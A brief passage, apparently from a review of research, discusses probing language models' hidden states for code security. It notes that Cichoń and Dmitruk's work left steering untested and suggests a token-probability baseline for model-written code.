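Most entries in the security column concern code that people wrote. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not try steering, and they say it is an open question whether the models use the direction their probes found. For model-written code, the token-probability baseline would be the easiest missing test to add, because running a stored program through the model to record its hidden states also produces the probability of every token.
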